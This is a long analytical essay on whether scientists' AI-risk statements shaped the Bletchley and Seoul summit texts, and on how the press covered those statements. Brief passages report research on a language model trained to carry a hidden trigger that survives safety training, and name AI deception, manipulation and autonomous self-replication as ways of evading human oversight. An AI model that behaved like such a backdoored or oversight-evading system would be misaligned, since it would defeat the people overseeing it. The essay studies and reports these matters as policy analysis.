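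He did name three subjects on which the communiqué talks and the summit's roundtables left big questions open. The first was open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Supporters consider it transparent and a check on a few American companies. Opponents point out that nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release. The second was how broadly to define safety, in particular whether to include bias and unequal economic effects. The third was the position of countries that would use AI without building it.

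The last two disputes help to explain the final text. A government that saw bias or inequality as a safety problem had good reason to resist a draft that put misuse and control first. In the Declaration, the governments list fairness, privacy, human rights and many other issues before turning to frontier AI, and call all of these issues "critically important". They also added disinformation to the risks that frontier systems might amplify, and wrote of helping developing countries to build their own AI capacity. They did not mention open source, perhaps because the 28 countries could not agree on it.

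On the day of publication, Fortune (2023) similarly described the Declaration as a "pretty good snapshot" of what the governments understood about AI, and called this unsurprising after so much lobbying. The scientists' statements were part of that lobbying but came near the end, after governments had been pressing their own interests for weeks. Governments could also refuse to endorse the text, which the scientists could not.

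### What became of the demands

The next table lists the two statements' demands that would have been easiest to recognise in an official text. The last column shows whether the closest wording in the Declaration was already in the leaked parts of the draft.

| Demand | Made in | Nearest wording in the Declaration | In the leaked draft? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licences for exceptionally capable systems | Consensus paper | None; countries could classify risks "where appropriate" | Not in the excerpts |
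| Legal liability for foreseeable harm | Consensus paper | Encouragement of "transparency and accountability" about safety plans | Yes |
| One third of research spending on safety | Both | Support for a safety research network, with no sum or share | Not in the excerpts |
| Registration of powerful models | Both | "increased transparency by private actors" | Yes, in substance |
| Power to pause development or shut systems down | Both | None | – |
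| Outside checks on advanced models | Both | Developers' responsibility to ensure safety, including through testing | In part |
| Advance commitments by companies on safety measures | Consensus paper | Plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate" harmful capabilities | Yes |

None of the scientists' demands appeared in the Declaration in their original form. The governments used "accountability" only to encourage developers to be open about their plans, not to make them liable. Transparency also falls well short of registration, because a company can publish a good deal about its models without telling any authority that it is building a new one.

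The Declaration is a harsh test of these demands, though, because licences, liability and registration are mostly matters for national law. The scientists knew this. In the statement CHAI published, the Ditchley signatories introduced compulsory registration with the words "In domestic regulation". A summit of 28 countries with different legal systems was unlikely to agree on a licensing regime in a few weeks, and any such promise would not have been legally binding.

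The demand for shutdown procedures is a fairer test, because it included a call for governments to cooperate. Bengio and colleagues likewise called for international safety standards based on what a model could do. Both are suitable matters for an international summit. The Declaration does not mention shutting anything down, and on standards the governments noted only that cooperation on "common principles and codes of conduct" might be relevant.

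The Ditchley group's version of registration had a further difficulty because it also covered open-source models, one of the subjects Clifford described as unresolved. The scientists may have been right about the risk, but they were asking governments to settle one of their hardest arguments at the last minute.

Some governments at Bletchley took up one practical demand, outside checks on new models, in the separate testing plan of 2 November. But the idea of such checks was well established before either statement appeared. Three leading AI companies had agreed in the summer to give a British government taskforce access to their models, and Clifford told MPs that the British had decided "early on" to hold a session for like-minded countries alone.

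### Four resemblances

Four phrases in the Declaration do resemble something in the statements, and each of them could be taken for a sign of influence.

The closest match in substance is on research. The Ditchley signatories wrote that "we need a global network of dedicated AI safety research and governance institutions", and the governments resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". The wording alone suggests influence, since no such phrase occurs in the leaked excerpts, but EU governments had finished voting before CHAI published the statement. The network therefore cannot have come from the published text unless somebody inserted it after the vote. A participant at Ditchley might have suggested it to an official earlier in October, or the signatories might have heard of it from officials. The Commission was also pressing for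 international collaboration on safety by the middle of the month, which is a simpler explanation than either.

The second resemblance is the reference to "alignment with human intent", which replaced the passage on AI systems seeking influence. The Ditchley signatories wanted advanced AI to be "demonstrably aligned with their designer's intent", but they again published too late to influence the declaration. Bengio and colleagues had published in time, but they wrote about aligning AI with "complex values", a more demanding goal because a system could do exactly what its designer intends and still treat other people badly. By 2023 "alignment" was an ordinary term in AI research, and an official could have found it in almost any source on the subject.

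The added remark that capabilities are "hard to predict" may have come from the consensus paper, in which Bengio and colleagues warned of "hazardous and unpredictable capabilities" in the most powerful systems. They published it a day before the deadline. But British officials could have added the remark without the paper. According to Clifford, one of Sunak's reasons for holding the summit was that even developers could not know in advance what their next models would be able to do, and Sunak had reached that view in the summer.

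The last of the four passages, on developers' plans to measure and mitigate harmful capabilities, is close to the if-then commitments in the consensus paper. But officials had already put almost the same sentence into the draft of 16 October. The scientists wanted a stricter version, with independent scrutiny and definite triggers.

Of the four, only "hard to predict" is missing from the leaked sentence and appeared in the consensus paper early enough for the declaration to have taken it from there. The phrase is short and the idea is common, so the match is very weak evidence that the paper influenced the declaration, and it would be weak even without the rival explanation.

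### What the dates leave open

The comparison rests on a small part of the draft. Milligan and Deutsch quoted about 175 words of it, while the Declaration has more than a thousand. The National printed many of the same passages, but it took them from Bloomberg, so it is not an independent source. A phrase that seems new in the Declaration may have been in a part of the draft that nobody quoted.

The choice of excerpts may also make the softening look more general than it was. Reporters tend to quote the most striking sentences, and the most alarming sentences in a draft are easier to soften than to strengthen. Somebody with the full text might find duller passages that became firmer. The removal of "dangerous" and of the lines on AI systems seeking influence is still clear from the wording, but nobody can tell from the leak whether the Declaration as a whole was weaker than the draft.

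The deadline is also somewhat uncertain. The Council restricted the circulation of its "final version", so outsiders cannot compare it word for word with the Declaration. Other governments may have asked for small corrections after 25 October, and the EU might have accepted a harmless one without a second vote, but an important addition seems much less likely.

If negotiators did settle the text by 25 October, they probably did most of the softening before the consensus paper was public. They had nine days to make changes, and the paper was available only on the last. Most governments had probably not seen the scientists' warning, so it would be unfair to claim that they read it and watered down the Declaration anyway. Bloomberg's leak is a likelier influence, because it made the draft's most dramatic sentences public on 19 October, and a nervous delegation might have wanted them out.

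The scientists may also have advised officials in private. British officials already knew Bengio, who sat on the advisory board of the government's AI taskforce, and copies of the consensus paper could have reached them before 24 October. The Ditchley group could also have sent its statement to officials in advance. Black is now a visiting fellow at the Ditchley Foundation, which helped to host the group's meeting, but according to Clifford, Black was on leave at a school of government in Oxford at the time of the summit. There is no sign that he had any part in the scientists' meeting.

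Finally, the consensus paper might have helped to keep the word "catastrophic" in the declaration after "dangerous" was removed. Sunak's influence could also explain this without the paper, since he had been pushing for the word since before the leak and the host of a summit has considerable power over its text. The paper made a difference only if some government wanted the word removed and then gave way on about the last day of drafting because of a paper that had just appeared online.

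The intermediate drafts could settle much of this question. If a version from 23 October already had the final wording on control and capabilities, the published paper did not change those sentences. If the wording changed on 24 or 25 October, the next step would be to ask the delegation that proposed the change what its members had been reading.

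## The Science version and the texts agreed in Seoul

Between the two summits, Bengio and colleagues turned the consensus paper into a journal article. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* came out in *Science* on 20 May 2024, 209 days after the original and one day before the Seoul summit opened. The four-page article appeared in the Policy Forum, the journal's section on science and public policy. Over the next two days, leaders, ministers and companies each published a text, and parts of those texts resemble what the scientists had written.

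### How the article came together

The submission and acceptance dates might show whether the authors had planned for Seoul from the start, but the public record is poor. Oxford's online repository gives an acceptance date of 9 September 2023. That must be a mistake, because it falls 45 days before the consensus paper came out, and the article cites the Bletchley Declaration, which governments did not agree until November. The repository has no submission date, and *Science* does not seem to have published one.

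In the article's references, Bengio and colleagues gave 12 February 2024 as the date they consulted several web pages, so they were probably revising the text that month. Kahneman, who died on 27 March, had approved the manuscript after peer review, so the reviewers had finished by then. The authors later cited two papers from April and a web page they had visited on 1 May. These late changes were presumably small. In a reply under *Paper in Science*, the announcement on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, one author recalled that the others had not gone through another round of approval for the final edits.

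The text was therefore still changing 19 days before its release, so if *Science* held back a finished article for the summit, it did so for less than three weeks.

### What the authors changed

The authors narrowed the title of the Science version by adding the word "extreme", while the organisers of the Seoul summit were broadening their subject from safety to include innovation and inclusivity. The article still covers injustice, surveillance and misinformation, however, so its text changed less than its title.

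Trevor Darrell, a computer vision researcher, joined the 24 original authors, and nobody left. The later version also has a statement of outside interests, which supplements the academic affiliations on the first page. Hadfield had been a policy adviser to OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, and Shai Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. In 2023, the year of the Bletchley summit, David Krueger had served as a research director of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, a team of AI specialists that Bengio also advised.

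The October version listed five research problems, with a sentence or two on each. The Science version, published in May, had a longer list and divided it by purpose. Some of the research was meant to make AI systems safe in the first place, for instance by making them honest and their decisions intelligible. The rest was meant to help regulators judge the risks, or to limit the damage when other precautions failed, and it included defences against AI-assisted cyber and biological attacks. The Science version also added the problem of how to take account of the values of the many different populations that AI affects.

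They also had better evidence by then. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, including Brauner and Mindermann, reported that they could train a language model to behave badly in response to a trigger, and that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The researchers had put the flaw there on purpose, so the experiment showed that such a flaw could survive safety training, but not that one would arise by accident. The article also cites a more reassuring RAND Corporation study, in which access to a language model made no measurable difference to the quality of teams' plans for a biological attack.

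The *Science* version kept the demand that a third of AI research budgets go to safety, and added an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concerned safety. The two figures measure different things, since companies publish only part of their research and papers vary greatly in cost. But the gap is so wide that a better measure would probably not have closed it.

The most important additions in the Science version concerned regulation. The October version had called for regulators to test advanced models before release. The May version also called for each developer to make a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A developer might claim that its model cannot help anyone make a dangerous pathogen, break that claim into smaller ones about the model's knowledge and its safeguards, and support each with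 test results. The regulator would then look for gaps. Engineers in other fields already work this way, and the paper cited guidance from European air traffic control, the British Ministry of Defence and the American regulator of medical infusion pumps.

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so uncertainty counts against release. The principle is sensible, but the authors' description of the science makes it hard to apply. They had written that researchers could test large models only by trial and error. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one, so a strict regulator might have to reject every safety case for a very capable model. Russell, at least, might have accepted that outcome, since he called it "utterly reckless" in the University of Oxford's press release to make AI systems more capable before understanding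 how to make them safe.

The Science version also proposed legal requirements that would take effect automatically when AI systems reached certain capability milestones and relax if progress slowed. The October version had suggested something similar, but only as a promise by companies until governments passed laws. Legislators who disagree about the speed of progress can support the same automatic rules, because those who expect little progress also expect the rules to have little effect. However, somebody must decide when a system has reached a milestone, and the company that knows most about the system may have an incentive to say it has not.

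The powers to halt deployment and to restrict AI systems' autonomy were also added after the arXiv version of 26 October 2023, so delegates at Bletchley are unlikely to have read about them.

### A Monday release

*Science* gives journalists its articles in advance under an embargo, which bars them from reporting on an article before a set time. The embargo on this one ended at 14:00 in Washington on Monday 20 May, which was 19:00 in London and 03:00 on Tuesday 21 May in Seoul. By Seoul time, the article therefore appeared on the opening day of the summit.

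Monday was an unusual day for the journal. News stories about *Science* papers tend to come out on Thursday afternoons because of the embargo, according to Cutts (2026) in *What is research journal embargo?*, a newsletter for science writers. Physics Today's *Who broke the embargo?* likewise describes a weekly burst of stories from *Science* and *Nature* on Thursdays and Fridays. The printed issue containing the article is dated Friday 24 May. On the normal timetable, journalists could have reported on the article from Thursday 23 May, the day after the summit closed.

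Somebody at *Science* or among the authors therefore probably arranged an early release because of the summit. The editors may have had another reason, since journals do sometimes publish single articles ahead of an issue. Still, the change of day is better evidence of deliberate timing than anything known about the choice of 24 October for the consensus paper. It also suggests the aim was publicity, because an article published hours before the leaders met could hardly change a text their officials had already negotiated.

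The journal's owner and publisher, the American Association for the Advancement of Science, did not mention the summit in its publicity. Its media release, which appears in Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, summarised the article and shortened the spending demand to "at least one-third of their budgets". Read literally, this would have required Google to spend a third of its entire budget on AI safety.

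Oxford's press office, by contrast, mentioned the summit in its headline and named Seoul in its second paragraph. It said that world leaders had pledged at Bletchley to govern AI responsibly, but that not enough had happened since. Philip Torr, a co-author, asked governments to move "from vague proposals to concrete commitments". Russell was more specific, saying that the paper called for strict regulation by governments and "not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry".

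The press office compared the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the US Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion to show how little governments were doing. The comparison is a little unfair, since the institute was about six months old and had no products to approve. A better example would have been a broken promise from Bletchley, where four major developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

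The press office also claimed that such a large and international group of experts had never before agreed on priorities for policymakers, but 24 of the 25 had already agreed on most of those priorities in October.

### What leaders, ministers and companies signed

The leaders' Seoul Declaration has the least in common with the article. Its nine paragraphs do not contain the words "catastrophic" or "severe", or refer to people losing control of AI. In the text published by the UK government, the leaders recognise the particular responsibility of frontier AI developers and "note" the companies' safety commitments. Diplomats use that verb to acknowledge a document without endorsing it.

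In the most practical part of the Declaration, the leaders supported efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. They also wanted the institutes to work together, and said more about this in an annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The Associated Press' *AI companies make fresh safety promise at Seoul summit* reported the result as an agreement to build a network of publicly backed institutes.

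The ministers' statement of 22 May is closer to the scientists' concerns. The ministers accepted that they had a role in establishing "frameworks for managing risks" from frontier AI in their own countries, and in promoting credible outside evaluations of models that could pose severe risks. They did not say whether the frameworks should be legally binding. Mexico and New Zealand signed only in Seoul, while Brazil, China and Ireland had signed only at Bletchley, although the EU, which includes Ireland, also signed in Seoul.

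In the AI Seoul Summit text, ministers gave examples of how a model might evade human oversight, including deception, manipulation and "autonomous replication and adaptation" without human permission. They also wanted more data on systems with "highly advanced agentic capabilities", meaning systems that can act on their own to pursue goals. Two days earlier, Bengio and colleagues had complained that existing governance initiatives barely addressed autonomous systems. The ministers addressed them in only one paragraph and proposed no rules.

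The companies' text is the most detailed. In AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promises to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework before the French summit. Each also promises not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The 16 companies included Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

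The companies promised not to build a dangerous model, but each would choose its own thresholds and judge whether it had crossed them. Each company would take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate". The companies also agreed to explain how outsiders take part in assessing their risks, "if at all". They could change their approach later as long as they published their reasons. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

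### When officials settled the texts

None of the Seoul texts seems to have a public drafting history like the Bletchley Declaration's, which includes a leaked draft and a vote in Brussels. But the circumstances of publication show that the main work on them was finished before the Science article appeared.

There is quite good evidence that the companies' commitments were circulated before they were announced. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), published on 21 May, included comments from 25 people. Many of them praised particular provisions, so they must have seen the text, or at least a summary, beforehand. Sixteen companies had also agreed to the text, and companies of that size usually take more than a day to sign anything.

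Three of the 25 had co-written the article. Bengio welcomed the promise to halt models that present extreme risks, Ya-Qin Zhang strongly welcomed the commitments, and Hadfield saw them as a significant step towards effective regulation. These three probably knew roughly what the companies would promise when Torr called for concrete commitments in the Oxford press release. They also sounded much happier with voluntary measures than Russell did, although Bengio added that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany them. The British government could therefore use some of the article's co-authors to promote its summit the day after others had criticised governments for doing too little.

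The date of the ministers' statement is harder to determine. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported the agreement at 13:40 GMT on 22 May, less than 44 hours after the embargo on the article ended. The 27 countries and the EU are very unlikely to have written the statement's 19 numbered paragraphs in that time. A delegation could in theory have read the article and asked for a new phrase, but a late proposal on a subject as sensitive as loss of control would have needed approval in many capitals.

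The leaders had even less time, since they adopted the text in Seoul on the evening of 21 May, within a day of the *Science* article's release. MLex's *AI Seoul Summit participants adopt Seoul Declaration, pledge commitment to responsible AI* (2024) reported the adoption early on 22 May, Greenwich time. Before Bletchley, the EU took five days to go from a final text to the end of its vote. If it followed a similar procedure for Seoul, its member states had the texts before the *Science* article came out.

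The broad subjects were settled even earlier. The hosts had said in the UK government's advance announcement, *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*, that countries would discuss inclusivity and innovation as well as safety.

### What the texts share with the article

The table sets the scientists' main ideas beside the closest wording from Seoul.

| Subject | Consensus paper, October 2023 | Science version, May 2024 | Seoul texts |
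| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response to dangerous capabilities | Companies commit in advance to specific safety measures | Legal requirements take effect automatically at capability milestones | Companies set their own thresholds; ministers plan proposals for shared ones |
| Proof of safety | Regulators test models before release | Developers must also make a safety case | Companies assess their own risks, with outside evaluations "as appropriate" |
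| Evasion of human control | Through deception, manipulation and self-copying | The same | Ministers recognise it as a possible severe risk |
| Licences for exceptionally capable systems | Yes | Yes | None |
| Binding rules for developers | Yes | Yes | None; ministers recognise a role in establishing "frameworks" |
| Research spending | At least a third for safety and ethical use | The same | No share or sum |
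| Public oversight bodies | Technical expertise and power to act quickly | The same, with far more money | Support for AI safety institutes, with no budget |

Nearly all the ideas that the article shares with the Seoul texts were already in the consensus paper. The ideas added between October and May are missing from the Seoul texts or appear only in a much weaker form. If officials had drawn on the new article, the texts would probably mention safety cases or automatic requirements, but they mention neither. The closest equivalent is the companies' promise to proceed with a model only if they judge that the remaining risk is below their thresholds. This somewhat resembles a safety case, except that the company both makes the case and decides whether it is good enough.

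The UK government announced that countries had agreed "for the first time" to develop shared thresholds. This was a real step beyond Bletchley, but ministers left open what should happen when a model exceeds a threshold. Bengio and colleagues had asked for binding law on that point.

The ministers in Seoul went further on loss of control than the negotiators at Bletchley, who had removed a sentence about AI systems that might seek influence and reduce human control. Six months later, ministers signed a text that named deception and unauthorised self-replication. China did not sign it, but this is only weak evidence that China had objected to the stronger language in 2023, because Brazil did not sign either and researchers had published new evidence in the meantime. Ministers may also have found it easier to accept such wording in a longer and more technical document.

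### Other places the ideas could have come from

The consensus paper of October 2023 might explain these resemblances, but the publication of the article cannot. In the paper, the scientists asked for commitments tied to "red-line capabilities" and for tests of a model's ability to replicate itself, and officials had almost seven months to read it before the Seoul summit. Any argument for crediting the scientists with the Seoul texts should therefore start with that paper, although it came out too late to change the Bletchley Declaration.

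The companies' own policies are the strongest rival to the consensus paper as a source for the thresholds in the Seoul commitments. Anthropic published a policy tying safety measures to dangerous capabilities in September 2023, about five weeks before the paper first appeared. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024, three days before the *Science* version. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, treats the Seoul commitments as high-level objectives and these three policies as more detailed statements of the same approach. In the British press release, OpenAI's representative also expressed hope that the commitments would spread practices like the company's existing framework. Three of the largest developers therefore promised in Seoul to do roughly what they had already announced.

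The British government had also been asking for such policies for some time. Before Bletchley, it had published guidance on safety processes and persuaded leading companies to describe their own. In its 21 May release, it presented the Seoul commitments as a continuation of that work and of companies' earlier promises to the White House and the G7. The release did not mention either version of the scientists' paper.

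The ministers' wording on evasion of oversight included "autonomous replication and adaptation", a term that Megan Kinniment and colleagues at METR had used in 2023 for an AI agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. Bengio and colleagues wrote of "autonomous self-replication" in their October paper and cited the METR study in the later version. The ministers' wording is closer to METR's than to the paper's, which suggests that it came from people who design evaluations, perhaps in the new AI safety institutes.

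On 17 May, Britain published the interim version of the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which Bengio had chaired since Bletchley. The report covered loss of control and recorded that experts disagreed about how likely it was. This treatment was more cautious than the article's and probably more useful to ministers with differing views. Governments had also nominated experts to advise on the report, so officials knew its contents well before the summit and did not need the article to learn Bengio's views on AI systems that escape human control.

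Officials had probably been negotiating before the interim report appeared on 17 May, so no one can be sure that ministers took a particular sentence from it. Drafts of the report, or a manuscript of the *Science* article, might have reached the negotiators earlier. But in their statement the ministers noted the interim report by name and resolved to support further reports of the same kind, and they did neither for the *Science* paper.

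## What the press reported, and what it left out

Whoever arranged for *Science* to publish the article on a Monday presumably, and reasonably, expected the Seoul summit to help it get press coverage. A summit has a fixed date, so an editor who might otherwise put off a story about the dangers of AI has to run it before the leaders meet or miss the occasion. Editors also assign reporters to a summit in advance, and they need something to write about while the diplomats talk in private. Scientists who think governments are doing too little give those reporters a story, with a conflict that readers can follow without knowing any computer science.

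In ordinary weeks, companies prompt many of the news stories about AI. The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate*, an older study of eight months of coverage in six British news outlets, traced most of the articles to industry concerns. Policy events seem to attract coverage too. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) analysed 24,827 English-language articles published up to 18 November 2023. Stories about regulation and security surged in the week of 7 May 2023, just after the White House met the heads of technology companies. Regulation and security was the largest topic in Britain, accounting for 31 per cent of the articles there.

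Xian and colleagues only tentatively linked the surge to the White House meeting, and they did not single out Bletchley, although the summit fell within the period they studied. Their search picked up only articles that named a well-known language model or used a term such as "LLM", so it would have missed some relevant stories, including the Reuters story about the consensus paper.

### Seven accounts of the consensus paper

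A Reuters report on 24 October 2023 mentioned the coming summit in its second paragraph, as did *‘We may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI,’ warn top academics* (2023) on the European technology site The Next Web. Both placed the summit in London, although Bletchley Park is about 50 miles away. The Guardian also linked the paper to Bletchley, and VentureBeat treated the summit as the reason the proposals mattered.

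Three other news organisations covered the paper without mentioning the summit. TIME described Sunak's efforts to promote international cooperation but not the meeting he was about to host. BetaKit had a Canadian angle, since several of the authors held posts under Canada's national AI strategy. A day later Hemmadi (2023), in *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety*, summarised the paper for The Logic, a Canadian business publication. The paper was therefore newsworthy without a summit, at least to a magazine that had followed the year's earlier open letters and to Canadian outlets that could write about famous Canadians.

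| Outlet | What came first | Demands reported | Summit mentioned | Criticism reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reuters | A third of AI research money for safety | One third; liability | Yes | Unnamed companies, on costs and liability |
| The Guardian | Liability for AI companies | One third; liability; licensing; auditors' access; advance safety commitments | Yes | Yann LeCun, on extinction |
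| TIME | Government action on extreme risks | One third; licensing; standards | No | Unnamed developers and commentators, on licensing |
| The Next Web | Loss of control | One third; standards; international cooperation | Yes | Unnamed businesses, on innovation |
| VentureBeat | The two "godfathers" and the one-third demand | Nearly all the main ones | Yes | LeCun, on urgency |
| BetaKit | Canadian signatories | One third; licensing; registry; whistleblowers; audits; power to pause | No | None |
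| Hemmadi | A "reorientation" of AI research | One third; registration; tracking of computing power; licensing; liability | No | None |

All seven stories reported the spending demand, a fraction that fits into an opening sentence, while registration or licensing needs a line of explanation. Stories that mentioned the summit were not more detailed about regulation. The two Canadian reports, in BetaKit and The Logic, did not mention Bletchley but listed both licensing and registration, which Reuters and The Next Web left out. This is probably because the Canadian outlets write for people in the technology business, who want to know what a new rule might require of them, though seven stories are too few to prove it.

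Nobody in these stories seems to have read the paper and disagreed with it. The only named critic was LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton. VentureBeat summarised his general view that current risks did not call for such urgent measures, and the Guardian reused a remark he had made to the Financial Times. The companies that "countered this" in the Reuters story were answering earlier warnings and calls for a pause. Reporters repeated existing objections, probably because they were publishing on the day of release and had little time to find a new critic.

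### What changed on the way to the reader

Reuters had the greatest potential reach. It supplies more than 1,000 newspapers and 750 broadcasters, according to a note beneath its story on the website of Voice of America, an American public broadcaster. Investing.com, the Malaysian newspaper The Star and the American trade magazine Insurance Journal (2023) also carried the story. The Indonesian site VOI published a rewritten version, *AI Researcher Urges Government And Company To Allocate R&D Funds*.

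All these versions go back to one reporter, Supantha Mukherjee in Stockholm, so fewer journalists independently judged the paper worth covering than the long list of outlets suggests. Because so many outlets carried this report, many readers probably learned about the paper from one of the least detailed accounts, which included two of its dozen or so demands.

Mukherjee at first called the paper a letter. Investing.com's copy of the Reuters story is marked as published at 02:56 New York time and last updated at 11:43, so the mistake may have stood for almost nine hours. Within an hour of publication, the South African site BusinessLive had posted the story as *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter warning countries* (Mukherjee, 2023), and it never corrected the word "letter". The Lincoln Daily News, an American local site, also kept the uncorrected text (Mukherjee, 2023).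 BusinessLive's headline put the Nobel laureate first, but this was a weaker endorsement than it sounded, because the laureate was Kahneman, a psychologist who had won the prize in economics.

The Next Web never corrected "open letter", and TIME missed one "letter" further down when it fixed its story. The label was already in use in May 2023, when The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) called even a one-sentence statement an open letter. The mistake mattered slightly because letters do not normally come with references and a policy supplement, so a reader who thought this was a letter had no reason to look for them.

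The number of authors also varied, though the difference is unimportant. The Guardian wrote of 23 experts, while the list Bengio and colleagues published has 24 names.

Press reports broadened the spending demand, which covered only the AI research budgets of large technology companies and public funders. Reuters applied it to "artificial intelligence companies and governments", which would include a start-up with five employees. The Next Web wrote of a third of companies' "R&D budget", which at a firm like Apple would cover research on screens and batteries. Hemmadi shortened it further, to a third of "their budgets", but was the only one to add that Bengio and Hinton had previously argued for as much as one dollar on safety for every dollar on capabilities, which makes a third look like a compromise.

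The Next Web based its headline on the paper's warning about loss of control but left out the opening condition, "without sufficient caution", which appeared several paragraphs into the article. Anyone who read only the headline saw a forecast instead of a conditional warning.

### The Ditchley statement in the Financial Times

The Financial Times covered the Ditchley statement as a story about China. It led with the news that several Chinese academics attending the summit had signed a warning about existential risk, and it named Yao as one of the signatories. Their attendance linked the story to Bletchley and gave the reporters a reason to run it that week.

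The newspaper's reporters covered more of the substance than Reuters had for the consensus paper, including compulsory registration, audits and shutdown procedures, but they reported some of the demands differently. The signatories had asked for an "international coordination process", which might be no more than a series of meetings, but the reporters described an international regulatory body. They also changed one third of research spending to 30 per cent. They wrote that AI "will" pose an existential risk, so they may have worked from the firmer Chinese version or simply chosen the stronger word.

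The Financial Times covered the same series of meetings again in March 2024, when a similar group met in Beijing and issued a statement, though there was no summit that week. A repost of that story, Today in the Markets' *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks*, opens with the scientists' call for cooperation like the cold war effort to avoid nuclear conflict. The British technology site Silicon UK also reported the meeting, in *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024). When the group met in Venice that September, Meaghan Tobin described the meetings in the New York Times as a rare point of contact between scientists from two competing powers.

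The Financial Times framed its October story around the Bletchley summit, but it might well have covered the statement in any week, because agreement between Chinese and Western scientists was evidently newsworthy in itself. Personal contact may have mattered as much as the date. In March the reporters wrote that they had "seen" the statement, a word journalists often use when somebody has sent them a document directly.

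### A crowded week

Groups that publish just before a summit compete for coverage with others doing the same. On Monday 30 October, the day before CHAI released the Ditchley statement, President Biden issued an executive order on AI and the G7 countries announced guiding principles and a code of conduct, according to Forrester's *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2023). The order required companies to report to the American government on the risks of their systems, which made it much more substantial news than a request from 19 experts. Some journalists wrote that the United States had "upstaged" the British summit, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* (2023). The professors were unlikely to keep the headlines if Sunak had trouble doing so.

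Biden's order competed with the Ditchley statement for coverage, but it also gave reporters something to compare the statement with. The Financial Times noted that the Ditchley proposals were more concerned with existential risk than Biden's measures, which also dealt with discrimination and jobs.

The press gave more space to personalities. The public relations firm PLMR, in *The UK AI Safety Summit*, recalled that the headlines before the summit were about absent world leaders and that Elon Musk then dominated the coverage. This is only one firm's impression, but Sunak held a public conversation with Musk on 2 November, which the Washington think tank CSIS, in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, described as controversial. Vice President Kamala Harris also gave a speech in London that drew attention to the harm AI was already doing.

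Other groups also published appeals. On 30 October the organisers of an open letter called for an international treaty with limits on the computing power used to train a model. They asked the summit to set up a working group to draft a plan for the treaty, which was a more specific request to the delegates than any in the scientists' two statements. PR Newswire's press release, *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023), lists Bengio, Yi Zeng and Max Tegmark among the signatories. All three also signed at Ditchley. Bengio thus signed three appeals in eight days, and an editor who had covered the first could reasonably have skipped the other two.

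The best-documented rival statement was a letter from people who objected to the summit's guest list. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) describes how the campaign group organised the letter with the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress, and gathered more than 100 signatories. The organisers wanted communities, civil society and workers to have a voice. They gave the story to the Financial Times first, then kept a list of the coverage that followed.

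That list, *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), has 49 entries, including BBC television's main evening news programmes. The count is generous. Three entries, from ABC News, the Houston Chronicle and a trade magazine, apparently link to the same Associated Press story, and the agency also has its own entry. The list also includes a Guardian article from 16 November, although the campaigners said their count ended on 6 November. Even without such entries, the letter, released two days before the summit, was a great success with the press.

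The campaigners had an advantage over the scientists in getting press coverage because they were criticising the summit itself. Reporters at Bletchley Park needed a critic of the event, and the campaigners were ready to call it a missed opportunity. The scientists largely agreed with the British government about which dangers deserved attention and wanted it to act more firmly, which made for less lively quotes. Connected by Data judged that articles written before the summit tended to focus on excluded voices, the emphasis on frontier AI, and geopolitical manoeuvring. The Ditchley statement fitted the geopolitical theme quite well, and better than the consensus paper fitted any of the three.

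The consensus paper came out eight days before the summit and six days before White House news filled the front pages the following Monday. That timing may have suited the press better than publication one day before the summit, because the summit was already close enough to mention and the White House news had not yet broken.

### The same quotation in May

The Reuters story of 24 October 2023 ended with Russell's remark that "there are more regulations on sandwich shops than there are on AI companies." The University of Oxford's press release for the *Science* article repeated the remark the following May, along with the preceding sentence about companies that complain of stifled innovation. The release also reused his lines about AI systems not being toys and about "utterly reckless" development, which the Guardian had printed in October 2023.

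There was nothing wrong with repeating the comparison between the regulation of sandwich shops and AI companies, and few readers probably noticed. But it was slightly out of date. The European Parliament had passed the AI Act in March 2024, so AI regulation was catching up, at least in Europe.

The repetition also suggests that reporters worked from prepared material, as matching quotations in different outlets usually come from it. By May, the University of Oxford was offering comments from Russell, Torr and six other authors, enough for a reporter to write a complete article without interviewing anyone. It also listed Brauner and Mindermann as available for interview.

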